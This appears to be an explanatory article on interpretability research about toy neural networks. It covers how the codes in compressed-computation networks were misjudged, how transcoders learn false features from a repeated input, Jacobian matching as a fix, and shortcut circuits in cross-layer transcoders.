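Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the mechanism as a code. Each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it activates with a weight of about 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights read each feature from the neurons in its codeword. They are nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, and a pseudoinverse is the standard way to undo a matrix as far as possible.

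To test this description, they moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. In every case, the second feature then had the largest output. So the choice of neurons, rather than the exact activations, identifies the feature. The test was fairly easy to pass, though, because the large weights are all similar and the swap changed little except the positions.

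Rebuilding the network is stronger evidence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a network from the learned codewords and three numbers (one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all others and a scale for the output), and its loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. Codewords they designed themselves, with five neurons each and little overlap, gave a similar loss, at 1.12 times the trained network's. Random codewords without adjustment gave 1.9 times. The exact codewords therefore matter less than keeping their overlaps small.

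Three things remain unexplained:

- The large weights are not all equal, and making them equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.
- The output weights differ slightly from the pseudoinverse, and the difference lowers the loss.
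- It is unclear whether there is anything special about the codewords the network learned.

The success also depends on how errors are counted. When a feature is active alone, the network outputs only 0.81 of the correct value, because a stronger output would leak more into the other outputs. By the rank argument above, 50 neurons producing 100 outputs of this strength must leak enough to make the total squared error on one-hot samples at least 38% higher than the naive solution's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot squared errors for each feature that are far lower than the naive solution's, but they include only samples where that feature is positive, which leaves out most of the leakage. The network shares its neurons, but this is an improvement only if a few large errors are worse than many small ones.

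Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same effect of the loss in their own set of 400 small networks. They measured how much the features interfere under the best possible linear readout. With 50 neurons and 100 features, interference was 18.6 times the theoretical minimum in networks trained on squared error and 1.0006 times in those trained on the fourth power of the error. But it was only 1.02 times the minimum for untrained random directions, so low interference alone does not show that a network has learned a mechanism. Training on the fourth power still helped somewhat, since a linear classifier could detect every feature in those networks with up to about four features active, compared with three for random directions.

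### Checks that could have found the error earlier

Braun and colleagues controlled the features, their frequencies and the target outputs, but the weights were learned in training. They inferred the mechanism mainly from a loss below the naive baseline and from several neurons contributing to each output. The network from Toy Models of Superposition is safer in this respect because anyone can read its stored directions from its weight matrix W.

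Writing the weights by hand removes doubt about which mechanism a network uses. Braun and colleagues also handwrote a network that adds up four wave-like functions, each computed by its own ten neurons and switched on by its own input. APD approximately recovered the four groups but assigned some weights to the wrong component. They picked this example from many runs. They suspected that APD struggled because the network was handmade. A handwritten mechanism may be unlike those that training produces, so a tool's failure on it is harder to interpret.

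For a trained network, several inexpensive checks could have exposed the problem.

It helps to work out what the neurons have to produce. Braun and colleagues noted that W_EᵀW_E is only a "noisy identity", and they checked how much of the noise in the output came from it. Most came from the neurons, so the embedding looked harmless, but a small error can change what training rewards. Replacing W_Eᵀ with the pseudoinverse of W_E at the output would have made the residual connection exact and M zero, and retraining would then have shown that the advantage was gone.

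It helps to calculate the best possible loss for a simple case. On clean one-hot samples, a network with 50 neurons and no biases cannot have a loss below 0.0833. A lower loss on these samples would have shown that the neurons were doing something other than computing ReLU functions.

Varying the number of dimensions can test where the advantage comes from. More dimensions reduce the overlaps between features, which should make the functions easier to compute. But if the advantage comes from mixing, it should shrink as the number of dimensions grows beyond 1,000. By the formula above, the lowest possible loss would rise from roughly 0.064 to 0.072 with 10,000 dimensions.

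Testing each network at other feature frequencies would have shown that networks trained on rare features had learned a different solution from those trained on common ones. A single curve of loss against frequency had hidden this difference.

The error does not invalidate all the results for APD and SPD. Both teams compared the components with the network's actual weights, and SPD's components for W_in matched them closely, a result that does not depend on what the network was computing. But the tests could not establish that either method can separate functions that share neurons.

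Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the repaired network for that test. Its mechanism is much better understood, but their three-number description still has a loss 13% higher than the network's. If a method's components differ slightly from the description, the method could be wrong, or it could have found part of the mechanism that the description leaves out. Removing the components and measuring the effect on the network's output would help show which is true.

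## A repeated input that creates a false feature

In the compressed-computation experiments, researchers misjudged what their network was computing. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic avoided that risk by choosing an exact formula, the absolute value, as the target. He found that repeating a single input in 5% of samples could make an interpretability tool learn a feature the formula does not contain. Olah calls the note "very preliminary".

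The tool was a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. In language models, transcoders replace the MLP layers, where neurons compute on each activation vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used them to trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones.

Accurate outputs are not enough for that purpose, because a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while computing them differently, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps. A transcoder that uses the same mechanism as the original layer has what Olah calls mechanistic faithfulness.

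### Absolute values with one repeated sample

For each coordinate, the target is

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

The function therefore has two true parts per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder with one unit for each part can copy it exactly.

In the generator, each coordinate is active with probability p, the density, and then uniform between −1 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. In a chosen fraction f of the samples, the generator instead outputs the fixed point

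r = (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0).

Without repetition, the transcoder learned almost exactly the true parts. With f = 5%, it also learned a unit that responds to r and writes r. It still had units for the three coordinates involved, but their reading directions had rotated so that these units did not activate on r. The absolute value function works the same way on r as on any other input, so the extra unit is a false feature.

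A unit for a repeated sample can also be correct, if the network the tool is supposed to explain stores that sample. In a second extension to the work of Henighan and colleagues, Adam Jermyn trained their small network on 30,000 samples, with one sample appearing five times. The network stored that sample alongside four ordinary features, in place of a fifth. Deciding whether such a unit is false therefore requires examining the network as well as the data.

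### Why one unit is cheaper than three

Olah used a sparsity penalty based on the function tanh, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. In the version from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), it is

λ Σⱼ tanh(4 zⱼ‖dⱼ‖),

where zⱼ is the activation of unit j and ‖dⱼ‖ is the length of the direction it writes. The penalty is close to λ for any clearly active unit, so it roughly counts active units. An L1 penalty keeps growing with the activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had tried tanh to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes, but at that time it produced many high-frequency features that were hard to interpret. Olah found that with plain L1, transcoders learned duplicate units.

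Both of the following solutions reproduce r exactly.

| Active units at r | Size of each contribution | L1 penalty | tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three true parts | 1 | 3λ | 3.00λ |
| One unit for r | √3 | 1.73λ | 1.00λ |

With tanh, the false unit saves 2λ each time r occurs, or 2λf per sample on average. SAEs learned pairs of one-hot features for a similar reason.

The saving has a drawback, because the true units have to be off at r. Suppose a unit for the positive part of x₁ has no bias. To be correct when only one coordinate is active, it needs a weight of 1 on x₁ and weights of zero on x₂ and x₃, since it must stay off when either of those is the only active coordinate, whether positive or negative. Its input at r is then 1, so it fires.

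The unit can stay off at r only by behaving worse on other samples. For example, a unit that reads x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ is off at r, but it fires at half strength when x₂ is −1 and everything else is zero. Other units can cancel the resulting error, but then more units are active.

This explains why both repetition and a sparsity penalty are necessary. Olah varied the two and found that their product controlled whether the false unit formed. That fits the average reduction in loss of 2λf, which has to outweigh the increase on ordinary samples.

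The false solution can also fail on inputs close to r. Suppose the false unit outputs r × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and the other three units are rotated as in the example. The output is correct at r, but at (1, 1, 0) the false unit is off and the rotated units give (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0).

### How to detect the false unit

Olah measured memorization from what each unit contributes to the output at r. If this contribution is the vector v, the unit's score is

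ReLU(v · r/√3 − max(v₁, v₂, v₃)),

and the transcoder's score is the sum over its units. A true part contributes (1, 0, 0), which gives 0.58 − 1 before the ReLU and therefore a score of 0. A unit that writes all of r gets 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A unit that combines only two of the three coordinates gets 0.15. Olah calls the measure crude, and it requires knowing which input is repeated.

Olah also compared each unit's contributions over many samples with those of the true parts and an ideal unit for r. A sparse fit then showed which of these explained the unit's contributions, and how much they left unexplained. This revealed the rotated units as well as the false one.

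The usual direction scores could easily miss both. With 100 coordinates, there are 200 true parts. If three of the matching units read x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ and its two counterparts, their reading directions have a cosine of 0.82 with the correct ones, but the MMCS for reading directions would still be 0.997. The MMCS for writing directions would be 1, despite the extra unit.

### Matching the layer's slopes

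The false unit gives the right output at r, but it responds incorrectly to small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first output should fall, but the false unit reduces its contribution to all three.

The Jacobian records these responses. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i with respect to input j. For the first three coordinates at r, the true Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The false unit in the example gives a block of nine ones. Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

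‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In the example this difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Changing the unit's gain and threshold while keeping its output at r correct could lower the difference only to 2, so a transcoder that relies on the false unit at r always incurs a penalty. Full Jacobians take a lot of compute for a large layer, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results gives an equivalent penalty on average.

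Jacobian matching eliminated the false unit in Olah's experiment, but the units for the three repeated coordinates remained slightly rotated. The method also has two other weaknesses.

First, a transcoder can match slopes with units that barely fire. A unit that outputs ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) has the correct slope of 1 at r, but an activation of only 0.01. Its penalty is 0.01λ under L1 and 0.04λ under tanh, although it would count as one active unit in L0. Olah observed this kind of behavior and found that the tanh penalty reduced it significantly.

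Second, a perfect match may be undesirable in a real network. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, activating that feature creates small slopes for the others too. Olah expects these to be side effects of superposition that a transcoder should leave out. The absolute value function has no such side effects, so the toy test cannot show how closely a transcoder should match a real layer.

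Researchers can still measure Jacobians in real models, where the true parts are unknown. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders matched the Jacobians of an 18-layer language model less well. They also describe transcoder units that act as lookup tables for single additions, such as a 6 plus a 9, where the model itself may use a more general method.

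*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. Units that closely copied single neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining units reached only about 0.05 on their own. Part of the mismatch arises because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed its number of active units, so the low similarity doesn't mean that the remaining units memorize repeated inputs.

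Transcoders can also recover planted directions better than SAEs. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each neuron's writing direction then serves as a planted direction. A transcoder recovered these with an MMCS of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for an SAE trained on the layer's output. Random directions would score below 0.25. The transcoder had the same form as the layer, which could have favored it, but it also scored higher than the SAE with a different sparsity rule. The MMCS does not measure whether the transcoder also had false units for repeated phrases.

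### Frequencies do not determine combinations

A generator can produce data that doesn't reveal this fault. In Olah's baseline, the transcoder passed on independent samples, so someone who had tested only those would have had no reason to suspect it.

Setting each feature's frequency does not prevent the problem. Suppose the density is 0.1 and r makes up 5% of the samples. The positive parts of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are then each active in 9.75% of samples. All three are active together in more than one sample in 20, compared with about one in 1,100 if they were independent.

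Pairwise correlations would reveal the dependence in this case, but they do not determine how often larger groups of features are active together either. Three features can each be active in half of all samples, with every pair independent, while all three are active together in a quarter of samples or in none. Most generators also draw new amplitudes for every sample, so even a common combination almost never produces exactly the same vector twice. Real text does contain exact repeats, such as software licenses and website notices.

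Adding r also raises the frequency of each of the three positive parts, from 5% of samples to 9.75%. A useful control would replace r with three separate one-hot samples, one for each of the three coordinates, each making up 5% of the data. The frequencies would be nearly the same (9.25%), but no sample would repeat the combination. If the false unit disappeared, the cause would be the repeated combination rather than the higher frequencies.

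### A shortcut across two layers

An ordinary transcoder can't depart far from the original mechanism, because it has to predict each layer's output from that layer's input alone. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose units read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This lets a single unit represent a feature that several layers build together, but it also lets the transcoder skip steps in the original computation.

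In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a two-layer network with handwritten weights. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it has to detect whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

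The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If c and d also differ, the sum is 2 and i = 1. If only one pair differs, i = 0.

With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer units. Eight first-layer units formed a lookup table. Four each recognized one of the four inputs for which i = 1 and wrote the correct results for both layers. The other four detected when a pair was equal. A transcoder trained separately for each layer did use e, f, g and h to compute i.

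The penalty is again lower with fewer units. Ameisen and colleagues' version joins all of a unit's writing directions into one long vector and penalizes its length. If a unit writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, and the penalty after tanh is about λ. Two separate units would have a total penalty of about 2λ.

The shortcut was easy because the data has only 16 possible inputs. If they are equally common, each makes up 6.25% of the samples, more than r did in Olah's experiment. A lookup table for 16 inputs is small, while a real language model would need an enormous one.

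One reader suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, because faithfulness matters most for predicting behavior outside the training data. For example, with a = 0.5, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the handwritten network gives i = 0.5, but the training data doesn't determine how the lookup table should respond to these inputs. The researchers liked the idea but replied that two mechanisms can differ even if they give the same output for every input, as two methods of multiplication do. The reader cared about such differences only if they led to wrong predictions.

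Changing an intermediate value can distinguish the two mechanisms without any new inputs. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly the original model and its replacement respond to such changes. If someone sets e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer reads them, the handwritten network always gives i = 0. The cross-layer transcoder still gives i = 1 for the same four inputs as before, because its first-layer units write that result directly. The transcoder therefore predicts the result of this experiment incorrectly, even though all its ordinary outputs are correct.

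The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In two other models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a unit wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. Both results fit the shortcut explanation, but features that several layers really build together could also produce them.
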